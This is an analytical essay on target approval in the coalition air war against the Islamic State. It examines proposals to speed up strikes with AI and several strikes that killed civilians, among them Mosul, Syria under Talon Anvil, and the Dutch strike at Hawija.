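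The dissents depend on where the officer served. The shortages went away where commanders had concentrated their drones and analysts. This supports Beckett's view that capacity mattered, but it also means commanders could shorten the wait for some targets by lengthening it for others.

Five interviews cannot establish how much each cause contributed. Beckett asked how long approval took but did not publish a log of packages, an average time or a breakdown into hands-on and waiting time. Some of his questions were also leading. He asked whether deliberate targeting was slower than doctrine recommends, then what had made it slow, and later whether AI or automatic target recognition could play a role. All five interviewees, including the officer who did not think the process was slow, said that several steps were good candidates for these technologies.

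Bolen also did not ask whether a later review had ever corrected an earlier one, or whether any check had prevented harm to civilians. Both questions bear directly on whether the vetting was redundant. In Kosovo, extra checks added little because staffs compared copied databases and repeated one another's mistake. A reviewer in Iraq who brought in a new source might have caught an error that earlier reviews had missed. Bolen's account does not distinguish between these two kinds of repeated review, and only the first is redundant.

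### What Beckett wanted AI to do

Beckett proposed using machine learning to search surveillance data and combine it with other reports. He also proposed automatic target recognition, software that locates and classifies objects in images or other sensor data. He matched these technologies to the three causes, but his evidence came from other tasks.

| Cause | Proposal | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
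| Too few analysts | Software that sorts video and combines intelligence | Research on combining data; a Pentagon project to pick out people and objects in drone video; a program that classified secret documents with about 90 per cent reliability |
| Too few surveillance aircraft | Sensors that find more targets than a human operator, and faster | A program that classified a set of 2,420 radar images with 99.55 per cent accuracy |
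| Redundant vetting | Faster vetting, or possibly none | None from an approval process |

The proposal for the analysts is the most plausible because they were not getting through the incoming data, and software that sorted it would directly address that problem. The time saved would depend on how long packages waited for analysts, which the study did not measure.

The proposal to save surveillance aircraft is weaker for planned targets. A sensor that recognises vehicles may find more of them per hour of flight. But if the rules require a drone to watch a building for a set number of hours, a better sensor does not reduce that number. To reduce it, commanders would have to decide to accept less video.

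Target vetting covers questions that a target recogniser does not answer, though Beckett suggested that these sensors could speed up vetting or "potentially even abolish" it. Military Times gives cash warehouses, car bomb factories and communications sites as typical deliberate targets. From the air, a building full of Islamic State money can look like the building next door. Analysts identified such places by combining imagery with intercepts and informants' tips, and a reviewer has to judge whether those sources are right. An image classifier that scored 99.55 per cent on radar images would still not check an informant's tip.

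Neither technology would have removed the need for Iraq and the partner governments to consent. Beckett acknowledged that political aims and rules of engagement were outside a commander's control, and he left them out of his proposals.

Beckett also recommended testing the systems in air exercises such as Red Flag, then fielding them in the Pacific with a person in control. His first "quick win" was a check of his own claims. Under his test plan, a person would make each decision in low-risk operations, supervise in medium-risk ones and stand outside the process in high-risk ones, which is puzzling because most people would expect supervision to increase with risk. He may have been thinking of the speed of a war against a major power, since he wrote elsewhere that lethal strikes should always remain a human decision, but he did not explain it. He also wanted doctrine to adopt Planned Dynamic,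 a shortcut that officers in Iraq had invented without AI.

The study reached more readers in September 2023, when Beckett's chapter of the same title appeared in Hayworth (2023), *Operation Inherent Resolve*, a collection of essays from the US Air Force's university.

### White House rules or missing intelligence

In *Flawed Jointness*, Lambeth instead blames the slow start "entirely" on a decree from the Obama White House. Vice Admiral Mark Fox, then CENTCOM's deputy commander, told him that the administration was reluctant to get involved and insisted on extremely restrictive rules to avoid killing civilians.

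By early 2015, targeting specialists at an air force headquarters in South Carolina were preparing detailed folders on the Islamic State's oil and money. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the White House invariably turned down requests to strike these targets because civilians might die. More analysts or better software would not have helped in these cases, because the folders were already complete when the strikes were refused.

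But later in *Flawed Jointness*, Lambeth writes that CENTCOM's leaders mistook the Islamic State for a revived insurgency and accepted inhibiting rules "quite independent" of Obama's constraints. If so, lifting the White House's restrictions alone would not have been enough. General Charles Brown, who took over the air campaign in June 2015, told Lambeth that avoiding civilian casualties was only one of several obstacles. Lambeth reports in *Airpower against the Islamic State* (2021) that Brown found a headquarters still working as it had in Afghanistan, where aircraft circled over friendly troops and hunted for individual leaders. Intelligence agencies and surveillance aircraft were slow to shift to planned targets. Brown thought that after more than a decade of this, his staff had half forgotten how to work out which fixed targets mattered most to an enemy.

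Tarini and colleagues put more weight on the shortage of intelligence. They write that in the first year the task force knew too little about the Islamic State, lacked people and tools, and faced very strict requirements for validating a target. Commanders had also not set clear priorities for planned targets, so staffs struggled to get surveillance aircraft for them. Hesterman admitted in June 2015 that he did not have "a well-developed target set". The folders in South Carolina, even if good, evidently did not provide enough targets for a whole campaign.

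The effects of rules and intelligence are difficult to separate, because stricter rules require more intelligence for each target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules demand 40 hours of unbroken video per planned target and the task force can spare 400 drone hours a week. It can then prepare ten targets a week, or twenty if commanders either halve the video requirement or double the number of drones. Lambeth would blame the 40-hour requirement for the limit and Beckett the 400 available hours, but the limit depends on both. Lieutenant General Bob Otto, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, linked the two when he told reporters, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the challenge was finding enough targets "that meet the rules of engagement".

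In this example, software that reads video twice as fast would leave the total at ten. It would help only if analysts were the tighter limit or if commanders trusted its results enough to ask for less footage.

Critics also pointed to aircraft that returned without dropping their bombs. Senator John McCain complained in 2015 that three-quarters of them did. The share that did release a weapon was even lower in 2014, at 11 per cent of air-to-ground sorties in August and 20 per cent in December. Slow approvals explain some of this. But most crews took off without a target and patrolled in case Iraqi or Syrian forces called for help, and some of those patrols would have ended without a strike whatever the approval rules. In the autumn of 2014 the Islamic State's fighters also responded to the air strikes by abandoning large convoys and making themselves harder to tell from civilians, which left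 crews with fewer targets to find.

Many of these accounts share witnesses and institutions. Beckett used Lambeth's draft, Croft spoke to both men, and Tarini and colleagues drew on Pittard's memoir. The US Air Force paid for the RAND history, and most of the officers who complained that air power had been held back were airmen. Tarini and colleagues say they had no direct information on how the allies or the Iraqi and Syrian partners saw the slow approvals. They often heard that Iraqi ground troops wanted faster strikes, but the government in Baghdad may have thought otherwise.

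### Whether the delay protected civilians

In June 2016 several Islamic State convoys fled Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Coalition aircraft attacked them only after drones had watched the vehicles for hours to make sure that no civilians were inside. Military Times observed that such a wait could be excruciating for troops on the ground. But there was no other way to learn who was in the vehicles, and approving the strikes sooner would have meant bombing them without knowing.

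Chris Harmer, a former naval aviator and an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, thought the coalition had its priorities wrong. In his view, a harder campaign might kill more civilians but end the Islamic State's rule sooner, and that rule was killing people too. Geoffrey Corn, a former army lawyer, replied that avoiding civilian deaths served the coalition's strategy by preventing a backlash among people whose support it needed.

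Harmer's case depends on whether faster approval would have shortened the war. Lambeth thinks the early restraint prolonged it by two years or more. Tarini and colleagues doubt that heavier bombing at the start would have brought a quicker victory, because no capable ground force was ready to take and hold the cities. Lambeth's own evidence supports them. When Austin presented his plan for a land campaign to the defence secretary, Ashton Carter, in early 2015, Carter found that it relied on Iraqi formations that "barely existed on paper". Building a force that could retake Mosul took most of another year. Faster approvals could have cut the Islamic State's income during that time, but they could not have removed the need for a ground force.

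The casualty totals cannot show whether the delay saved lives, because they mix planned and urgent strikes. By September 2016 CENTCOM had confirmed 55 civilian deaths in nearly 15,000 strikes, but the true number was likely to be higher because the count left out unconfirmed deaths. By May 2017 the coalition's count had risen to at least 603. Stars and Stripes reported that Airwars, an independent monitoring group, put the deaths up to the end of June 2017 at between 4,300 and 6,700. The best available test of whether the delay saved lives would be to compare civilian deaths from strikes on targets that waited six weeks with deaths from strikes approved in minutes.

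### Iraq's own strike process

On 27 October 2025 the coalition's task force validated Iraq's ability to run its own strikes. Iraqi personnel had completed the whole targeting cycle, from choosing the target to assessing the damage, in a live-fire exercise without American or coalition help, according to CENTCOM's *U.S.-led Combined Joint Task Force Certifies Iraqi Security Forces’ Independent Strike Capabilities* (2025).

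An Iraqi aircraft flying from an Iraqi base against a target in Iraq needs no permission from Qatar and no weapons approval from staff in Florida. Several of the bodies that reviewed targets in 2014 are no longer involved because one government now fills their roles. CENTCOM published no approval times, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster the process is. The Iraqis also have an easier task than the coalition did. Brigadier General Steven Rivera, who directed the task force's advisers, said the Islamic State's fighters were by then dispersed and its conventional threat degraded.

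## Iraq and Syria, 2015 to 2017: faster approval without AI

Coalition commanders shortened some approvals during the war by letting lower ranks approve strikes and seating the reviewers together in strike cells. Officers also found a quicker way to approve some planned targets, and the air operations centre in Qatar gave one team of analysts direct control over surveillance aircraft. These changes removed different kinds of delay, and critics blame some of them for civilian deaths.

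### Who could approve a strike

Lambeth writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that in September 2015 the four-star headquarters in Florida began to share its authority over strikes that might cause significant civilian casualties. It delegated more of that authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who ran the task force from Kuwait, and he passed it to the one-star generals in charge of the strike cells in Baghdad and Irbil.

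The coalition first discussed the change in public in April 2016. Colonel Steve Warren, a spokesman in Baghdad, said the level of approval depended on how many civilians a strike put at risk. Military Times reported that MacFarland decided some cases and lower-ranking officers decided others, while the strikes most dangerous to civilians might still go to Florida for approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* describes a narrower change, in which only MacFarland or his deputy could accept a risk to civilians. The one-star generals may therefore have approved only the safer strikes at that point.

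Warren said CENTCOM also delegated by type of target. Once it had seen enough requests to bomb oil lorries, for example, it could tell the task force to stop sending those requests. This is a careful way to drop a review because senior staff see a run of similar cases first, but it only works if they also learn how the earlier strikes turned out.

In September 2016 every strike still needed approval from a one-star general or higher, according to Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016). Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, then let colonels in the strike cells approve strikes. Lambeth writes that the coalition finally had enough approving officers to work around the clock.

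The limit on expected civilian deaths loosened over the same period. It had been zero for most purposes for about a year, but then planners could consider a strike that might kill a few civilians if the target was important enough. "This does not translate to more civilian casualties," Warren said, and the Pentagon insisted that its standards had not changed. An official quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) said that commanders were in a rush to get strikes right, not just to carry them out. Still, an officer in the region could now approve some strikes that the old limit would have sent to Florida. The coalition could have made one change without the other, by letting colonels approve strikes with no expected deaths and keeping approval of the rest at a higher level.

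Evidence that delegation sped up planned targets is hard to find. The average of four to six weeks dates from September 2016, a year after the first big transfer of authority. It is no shorter than the time Tarini and colleagues give for the early part of the war, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. That would make sense if most of the wait was for drone video.

### Reviewers in one room

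A strike cell brought together the people who would otherwise have reviewed a target package one after another. Khan (2021), who investigated the air war for the New York Times, describes cells that linked pilots, drone operators, intelligence and weapons specialists, lawyers and weather officers. Much of their conversation was by typed chat. To report who was in a building, for example, an operator typed a "slant", such as 4/1/3 for four men, one woman and three children.

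To approve strikes quickly, a cell needed an officer with enough authority to make the decision, as well as the right staff sitting together. Pittard and Bryant, whom Beckett quotes, complained that the cell at the Baghdad embassy had a restrictive and slow approval process early in the war.

Urgent strikes also took less work to approve. For a planned strike, staff normally ran the full computer estimate of civilian casualties, and several working groups might study video gathered over weeks or months. For an urgent one, Khan found, the cell was more likely to judge the risk from a live video feed. Planned strikes became less common as the war went on, so the campaign could speed up even if each planned strike took as long to approve as before.

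Another weakness of the arrangement was that everyone in a cell might depend on the same video feed. In January 2017 a drone struck a building in East Mosul where the cell believed there were four fighters. The first weapon malfunctioned and brought down only part of the building, so the drone fired again. When assessors later reviewed the imagery, they found four adults and four children moving in the ruins between the two strikes. The strike team had reported no civilians, which the assessors blamed on the drone's angle. The military accepted that eight civilians had died. More reviewers watching the same feed would probably have missed the civilians too.

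### Planned Dynamic

Officers in one strike cell invented a process they called Planned Dynamic, which Beckett says bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours. The name suggests they handled known targets under the quicker rules for urgent ones, but Beckett does not list the steps or say which reviews they skipped.

His only source for the three hours is Croft, who served late in the campaign, so the shortcut may date from the end of this period or after it. Three hours is also the fastest result, and nobody has published an average to compare with the usual four to six weeks.

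In the invented warehouse example, reviewers needed 26 hours of hands-on time. If real packages need anything like that, removing the waits between reviewers would not be enough to get a strike from proposal to approval in three hours. Staff must have done much of the work beforehand, shared it out among many people or skipped it. Beckett wanted the US Air Force to adopt Planned Dynamic as a third type of targeting, and to document it in the joint targeting manual once someone had shown that it worked. Before doing so, the air force would need to know which of those three explanations was right.

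### The fusion cell

General Brown, the air commander, had already tried to get more surveillance for planned targets. The task force divided its drones among named ground operations, and Brown showed the other commanders how little surveillance this left for studying the Islamic State's banks and oil. He also took some strike aircraft off permanent patrols over friendly troops and placed them where they could cover several areas at once.

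The Target Fusion Cell, which the air operations centre in Qatar set up in 2016, went further. It put target analysts beside controllers who could redirect a surveillance aircraft immediately, so the analysts no longer had to send a request to another office. Special operations forces had worked this way since 2006. The cell's chief, whom the air force identified only by his call sign, "Marvin", claimed that his team could do in hours or days what had traditionally taken weeks to months, with the same detail, precision and confidence (Rivezzo, 2016, *Coalition establishes new targeting capability, launches largest strike of the year*).

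On 8 December 2016 the coalition used the cell's work to attack oil tankers near Palmyra in Syria. Rivezzo reports that more than 20 aircraft knocked out 168 of them, and that another strike destroyed 20 more the next day. Lambeth gives 186 for the first day. The coalition's later assessments found no civilian casualties.

Marvin was describing the time needed to develop a target, which is only part of the time needed to approve one. The claim also comes from an air force press release and rests on a favourable example. Lambeth describes the tankers as concentrated in the open, where a drone can watch them far more easily than it can watch people inside a bank in Mosul. But the explanation for the saving is plausible. The cell removed the wait for a drone, which may well have been the longest wait, and didn't need to lower the standard of evidence to do so.

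The cell still drew on analysts far from Qatar. Two air force intelligence officers, Kreuzer and Dallaire, describe a wider reorganisation of this kind in a 2021 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power research centre. They say global communications and access to the whole intelligence community made rapid work on targets possible. Distance was evidently not a problem when distant staff helped build the package rather than reviewing it afterwards.

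### The strike in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi special forces were attacking part of al-Jadida, a district of western Mosul, when two Islamic State snipers fired at them from the second storey of a house. An American aircraft dropped one bomb on the snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) is the official account.

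An Iraqi observer asked for a strike on snipers, and his battalion and brigade commanders agreed. An Iraqi air controller then prepared the request with coalition advisers and sent it to the strike cell in Irbil. Staff there looked at intelligence on the fighters, past reports of civilians in the area and the position of friendly troops. Weapons specialists compared the available bombs. The officer with target engagement authority confirmed that the snipers were a legitimate target and chose a 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuse. According to *Pentagon* (Copp, 2017), the Iraqis asked for help at about 8 a.m. and the bomb fell at 8.24.

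The approving officer expected the damage to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. But the Islamic State had stored explosives there, with more than four times the bomb's explosive weight, and the house collapsed when they went off. Isler found that the collapse and blast had killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors, four more next door and the two snipers. Witnesses and news organisations reported another 36 people who may have been there, but he could not establish what had happened to them.

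Other counts of the dead differ widely. A Pentagon file published by Airwars (2022) lists the monitoring group's range as 230 to 520. Iraqi civil defence workers reported at least 137 bodies, while the Iraqi military put the number at 61 and blamed the Islamic State.

Isler concluded that the strike was lawful and that the approving officer could not have predicted the result. He was himself the deputy commander for air at the coalition's land headquarters in Iraq, according to Air Force Times' *With 500 bombs a week, Mosul airstrikes mark the most kinetic phase* (2017), and he addressed his findings to that headquarters' commander. He told reporters that an Iraqi investigation had agreed with him (Garamone, *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike*, 2017).

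A more senior officer probably would not have stopped the strike. Iraqi troops had held the same line for three days with the house in direct view, and neither they nor the drones had detected the families going in. A general in Florida would have had the same information. Even before Townsend's change, a senior officer could approve strikes on urgent targets like the snipers in minutes. Fighters had told the next-door neighbour to move his family out by that morning, but no one in the strike cell could ask him.

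The pace of the battle is a better reason for concern. Military Times' *U.S. military* (2017) counts 12 strikes in al-Jadida alone that day. Isler lists 81 attacks in support of the Iraqi special forces, or one every 18 minutes if spread over 24 hours. At that rate, a cell has little time to check who might be on the floors below.

### Talon Anvil

The accusations against Talon Anvil are more serious because they concern officers who avoided the checks. Talon Anvil was a secret strike cell that operated from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people. Delta Force, an elite US Army unit, ran it as part of Task Force 9, which directed the ground offensive in Syria. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti, Khan's colleagues at the New York Times, reported that the power to approve strikes was delegated further there than under Townsend's order. A senior official told them that this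 power had in effect reached the senior sergeant on shift.

The cell still had to identify the enemy and check for civilians before an offensive strike, which often meant flying a drone over the target for hours. Strikes in defence of allied troops faced far fewer restrictions. Former members of the task force said that in early 2017 the cell began to describe nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the reasoning was that a target behind the lines might one day be on the front line. The classified rules of engagement warned against using self-defence this way. By late 2018 Task Force 9 was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its strikes, according to an air force officer who had reviewed them.

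The cell already had someone in the room who could approve a strike, so these claims mainly saved it the time spent watching the target. Delegating approval had not removed that wait, and the operators felt hampered by it.

A former air force intelligence officer described a strike in March 2017 in Karama, a farming town in Syria. The cell had received a tip that a building there was a training centre. Sensors suggested that there was an enemy phone or radio in the neighbourhood but could not narrow its location to a block. The cell ordered a self-defence strike without waiting for confirmation. The officer's team then counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 with lighter injuries, very probably civilians. A special operations official told the newspaper that the cell's strikes in the town had killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

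The best-documented case came later, at Baghuz in Syria on 18 March 2019. The task force called in a self-defence strike after checking standard-definition drone video. Staff at the headquarters in Qatar were watching the same ground on high-definition video from another drone and could see a crowd of women and children. They did not know a strike was coming, and CENTCOM says the task force did not know about the better drone. CENTCOM acknowledged 80 deaths. It identified 16 fighters and four civilians, said it could not be sure whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, and defended the strikes as justified. A call to Qatar would have taken minutes and given the task force a clearer picture. The headquarters in Qatar had information of its own, unlike the reviewers before the Belgrade embassy bombing, who had only compared copies of the same mistake.

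Much of this account comes from anonymous witnesses to secret operations, though four of them had worked with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Several current and former special operations commanders denied that recklessness was widespread. A senior official acknowledged some bad strikes but called them rare and said people who showed poor judgement lost their posts. Even one of the critics said the vast majority of the strikes had killed only fighters.

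Waldman and Paradis would keep the self-defence route but add an automatic audit after every strike that bypasses the normal process. They point to a battle at Deir al-Zour in 2018, when air strikes helped 40 Americans hold off about 500 attackers. The threat was obvious, and the orders appear to have gone through the Qatar headquarters. RAND's historians also recommended changes to self-defence rules, according to Air Force Times' *Air war against ISIS holds lessons for future battles* (2021).

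An audit would add no delay before a strike, but it would need evidence. RAND found that staff investigating civilian deaths received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. Two former participants said Talon Anvil had begun turning drone cameras away just before impact.

### Planned strikes that went wrong

Strikes planned far in advance also killed civilians. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was as common in these strikes as in urgent ones. In January 2017, the coalition carried out a planned strike on what it took for a headquarters of foreign fighters in Mosul. It had predicted no civilian casualties, but the strike killed 16 civilians in three homes and left the Islamic State's buildings down the street untouched. Khan's sample consists mostly of strikes suspected of harming civilians, so it can't show how often planned strikes failed, but it does show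 that a long review did not always prevent misidentification.

Sometimes the delay made the evidence worse. In March 2017 American commanders struck two supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria. They had identified both earlier but held off until allied ground troops were advancing on the town. By then the intelligence on each consisted of a single report several months old. One target package included a warning that there was not enough evidence that only fighters used the building. Staff had one minute of video of the first target and less than two minutes of the second. At least ten civilians died in the strikes on Tabqa that day.

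In another case, observers saw three children on the roof of a house in western Mosul on the day of a planned attack. The package went back to the targeting team, which added the children to the casualty estimate. After further surveillance, the observers concluded that the Islamic State was making weapons inside, and the coalition bombed the house. Relatives and neighbours told Khan that 11 members of one family had died and that there had been no weapons. The extra review had not revealed the rest of the family or corrected the mistake about who they were.

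### Civilian deaths before and after delegation

The coalition's published count rose steeply after colonels began to approve strikes.

| Date of the count | Civilian deaths acknowledged since 2014 | Who could approve strikes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | At least 26 | Generals, with the riskiest cases still going to Florida |
| September 2016 | 55 | One-star generals and above |
| May 2017 | At least 603 | Colonels in the strike cells |
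| December 2021 | 1,417 | The main campaign was over |

Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed 4,300 to 6,700 civilians by the end of June 2017, at least seven times the coalition's figure from the month before. The Airwars estimate covers the whole war up to that date, so it cannot by itself show that deaths rose after strike approval was delegated.

The early official figures are also unreliable. A military investigation found that a single strike at Hawija in June 2015 killed as many as 70 people, more than the coalition had acknowledged for the whole war by September 2016. Some of the apparent rise therefore comes from officials' delays in acknowledging earlier deaths.

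The larger difficulty is that deaths would probably have risen even if every decision had stayed in Florida, because the fighting moved into dense cities just as colonels gained their new powers. The battle for Mosul began in October 2016 and the battle for Raqqa in June 2017. In March 2017 the coalition was dropping more than 500 guided weapons a week on Mosul, and 605 in one week. In mid-2016 it had dropped about 3,000 bombs a month across Iraq and Syria combined. Families in Mosul gathered in shared shelters that drones could not see into, and the Islamic State forced some of them to move with its fighters. Drones were also in short supply during both battles.

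A count of deaths per strike would allow for some of this. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen the classified data, said the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in every year that Talon Anvil operated, and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. He thought commanders had failed to stress the importance of reducing harm. Townsend denied this and blamed the deaths on the misfortunes of war. Waldman and Paradis suggest that the rate was higher than in Afghanistan partly because the United States had fewer of its own troops in Syria and relied more on what local allies told it. The rate was also already rising before late 2016, so the colonels' new authority can't be the only cause.

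### Lambeth's case for speed

Lambeth thinks moving too slowly did the greater harm. In a paper for the Mitchell Institute (2021), he argues that the White House and CENTCOM should have attacked the Islamic State's strongholds in Syria from the start, but instead adopted strict rules meant to win over the local population. He thinks this early restraint prolonged the war by two years or more. If he is right, the harm from slow approvals includes the deaths of everyone the group killed in those extra years, which are not included in counts of deaths from air strikes.

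By the spring of 2016, after the first round of delegation and the approval of new kinds of target, air strikes had cut the Islamic State's oil production by about 30 per cent. Its black-market oil revenue had fallen by as much as half, and estimates of its monthly recruitment had dropped from about 1,500 to 200.

But most of Lambeth's complaint is about which targets Washington allowed and how much risk it would accept. Giving a colonel authority to approve strikes would not have helped if the rules still barred attacks on the oil lorries. Lambeth's account of July 2016 also gives some support to Tarini and colleagues, who doubt that heavier bombing early on would have brought a quicker victory. By then the coalition was dropping more than 3,000 bombs a month, but he writes that the Iraqi army was no closer to retaking Mosul, because so many of the targets had little strategic value.

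## Hawija, 2015: a strike that passed coalition and national review

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a group of warehouses in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State was making car bombs. Explosives stored there blew up and wrecked the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. The strike was planned in advance and went through the required checks, in which American intelligence agencies, coalition boards, Iraqi commanders and a Dutch officer with a red card all had a chance to object. Lieutenant General Terry, who ran the campaign, approved the target himself, three months before CENTCOM began to share its authority over riskier strikes.

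An American officer investigated the strike that summer and found it lawful (United States Army Central, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, 2015). The memorandum was addressed to the commanding general of US Army Central. Terry held that post while also commanding the campaign, so he received the findings on his own decision. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike. A commission of inquiry chaired by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager then spent four years on the case, and its report gives a much fuller account of what each reviewer knew (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

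### A target developed in Virginia

American analysts located the site in December 2014, and a targeting cell at Langley air base in Virginia did much of the early work. The cell had four reports describing the place as a car bomb factory and weapons store. A Pentagon office that specialised in homemade bombs added that vehicles could drive through the buildings, which would suit a car bomb workshop. The explosion suggests that the analysts were right about the buildings' purpose, but they knew much less about how much explosive was inside and who lived nearby.

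The commission could not establish how many hours anyone had spent watching the site, or whether the analysts had studied civilian life in the streets around it. Between December and April, the analysts had 13 sets of images, only three of which showed activity inside the compound.

Every American intelligence agency had to agree to the target before it could go further. The CIA agreed, based on four human sources, but commented that a strike could damage the residential neighbourhood next to the site.

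### How the casualty estimate fell to zero

The cell in Virginia proposed five 500-pound-class bombs. The collateral damage estimate was "CDE-5 High", meaning staff expected at least one civilian casualty, and the coalition's limit was zero. Planners in Florida and Qatar therefore changed the weapons to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound guided bombs, whose casings throw fewer fragments. This lowered the estimate to "CDE-5 Low". The planners still expected one casualty, the site's guard, if the strike took place by day, but none if it took place at night. They also expected damage to the neighbouring buildings, the nearest about 12 metres away.

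The lower estimate brought the strike within the coalition's limit. It also led to Dutch involvement, because only the United States and the Netherlands had the small bombs, and the Americans were using theirs in Syria. "CDE-5 Low" was the highest result a Dutch officer in Qatar could accept without consulting his superiors. If the estimate had stayed at "High", he would have had to refuse the strike or refer it upwards, possibly as far as The Hague.

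In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, one member said it looked as if staff had kept calculating until they reached zero. That is partly unfair, since the method exists to help planners find less harmful weapons. But the planners' choice of smaller bombs reduced only the bombs' own blast, not the explosion they could set off. At Hawija, the 500-pound bomb failed to explode, and the huge explosion that killed the neighbours followed as soon as the first 250-pound bomb hit.

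### What reviewers knew about the explosives

The American estimation rules leave out secondary explosions because nobody can measure or predict them consistently, but commanders are supposed to keep the additional risk in mind. Everyone in the chain knew there were explosives at Hawija. Photographs shown to a coalition board recorded about six detections in April and May, but no quantities.

The American investigating officer concluded that reviewers had understood the risk and reduced it by following the required procedures. To support this, the officer examined 13 other attacks on bomb factories and found no damage that would have led anyone to expect a disaster. The comparison is useful but weak, because some of those attacks came after Hawija and Terry could not have known how they would turn out. The sample is also small. If one such strike in ten caused a catastrophe, there would still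 be about a 25% chance of seeing none in 13 strikes (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

The officer also wrote that nobody had expected the attack to cause any collateral damage, although the planners had expected some damage to the buildings next door. Yet in the same memorandum, the officer recommended that commanders assume an attack on a bomb factory will set off some secondary explosions.

Airwars (2023) found that such explosions recur throughout the declassified American assessments of civilian harm, including those on strikes against fuel lorries. The assessments were made because someone suspected that civilians had been hurt, so they can't show how often bombing an explosives store ends this way, but they suggest that reviewers met the problem more than once.

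The commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed the quantity of explosives at the factory. It also held that Terry had knowingly taken a risk, since he had limited intelligence and there were homes nearby. He had to weigh that risk against the people whom car bombs would kill if the factory stayed open. Islamic State car bombs often killed many civilians, and there was heavy fighting around the oil refinery at Bayji, an hour's drive away. However, the official assessment was that destroying the factory would only "moderately degrade" the group's ability to make car bombs for that battle. The commission left it to the courts to decide whether he had struck the right balance.

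### Four days of approvals

After almost six months of development, the package went through the coalition's approval bodies in a few days.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | A coalition working group in Qatar | Passed the target for further development |
| 29 May, 3 p.m. | The coalition's targeting board | Validated it as a car bomb factory |
| 29 May, 6 p.m. | Terry, at an American board in Kuwait | Approved it and asked for a quick strike |
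| 30 May | The targeting staff | Finished the proposal, including the weapons and the estimate |
| 31 May | The deputy commanders at the air operations centre and the task force | Gave final approval for 2 June |
| 31 May | The Dutch in Qatar | Received the formal request |
| Unknown | The Iraqi sector commander, then headquarters in Baghdad | Approved it |

Terry approved the target a day before the staff had finished work on how to strike it. He may have seen a nearly complete plan, but approving the target before the plan was finished left little chance for a late discovery to change his decision.

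The CIA's comment about the neighbourhood also seems not to have reached the board. The papers for the board on 29 May named only the warehouses east and west of the site as a concern for collateral damage, and recorded no legal or political concerns. CENTCOM representatives told the commission that comments from the intelligence agencies inform the choice of weapons. The commission found no clear evidence of what had happened to the CIA's comment.

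Iraq's approval shows that reviewers with local knowledge do not always refuse dangerous strikes. Jumaa Inad, the sector commander who later became defence minister, told the commission that the factory had to be destroyed even if people died in the attack.

### What the Dutch could see

The commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan formally held the red card. He delegated it to officers at the air operations centre in Qatar, who checked each proposed strike against the law of war and the Dutch rules of engagement. They could refuse a strike or ask for changes, and had to refer doubtful cases to a higher level. Until May 2015 one man did this job, working 16 hours a day on average with no day off. By the time of the Hawija strike, two officers did it, both of them pilots.

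They had access to the coalition's working group and its targeting board, and they saw the photographs and the list of explosive detections, but not the sources. One of them could not remember anyone ever naming the CIA in a discussion of a target. He recalled Hawija as an industrial site with no residential area within a few hundred metres. American damage assessors later described a residential area about 150 metres (500 feet) to the north, where the blast had destroyed 25 buildings and severely damaged 52. People lived in the industrial zone too, including families who had fled fighting elsewhere.

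The pilots who flew the mission knew even less. Their file mentioned the six detections but not where people lived. They released their bombs from 8 to 16 kilometres away, too far to make out details on the ground.

The Dutch officers questioned the timing. The first plan set the strike for 9 p.m. One officer pointed out that people go outdoors at that hour to cool off, and the other remembered worrying that worshippers would walk home from a mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted at first, because a later attack meant rearranging the tanker aircraft, but agreed to 11.58 p.m. The commission praised the officers for raising the issue. They had considered how people spend a hot evening and found a risk that the package had missed, though the later time could not protect the people asleep in the zone.

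The Dutch also turned down other strikes when they saw a reason to. In May 2015 they rejected a planned attack after extra drone video showed civilians near the target. On another occasion, after consulting The Hague, they declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because its collateral damage estimate was "CDE-5 High". At Hawija they saw no such reason in either the video or the estimate.

### A second signature without a second look

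Apart from the timing, the Dutch review relied on the American analysis. A red card holder could ask whether a car bomb factory was a lawful target and whether an estimate of no civilian deaths fell within the Dutch rules. The answer to both questions was yes, but those answers were only as reliable as the American description of the site.

The detachment commander told the commission that he had left the assessment to his officers in Qatar and trusted the American information completely. If the Americans thought a target was good enough, he said, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

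Restrictions on intelligence sharing made this hard to avoid. The Netherlands was outside the group of five countries that shared intelligence most fully, so it often received a conclusion without the reports behind it. Without seeing the reports, a reviewer can't tell whether four of them rest on four witnesses or one, or whether "six detections" means a few sacks of fertiliser or a warehouse full. The United States had reasons for its secrecy, since sharing a report can expose the person or equipment that supplied it. The Dutch government says it protects its own sources this way too.

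Secrecy explains only part of it, because Denmark was also outside the group but sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A senior official at the Danish defence college told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer had found the intelligence too poor. The Dutch had no intelligence officer in Qatar until mid-2016, and they had put their legal adviser in Jordan because of the sharing rules. The coalition partly relaxed those rules for other countries' lawyers in February 2015. The Dutch decided in May to move their adviser to Qatar, but he did not start there until the end of June, a few weeks after the strike.

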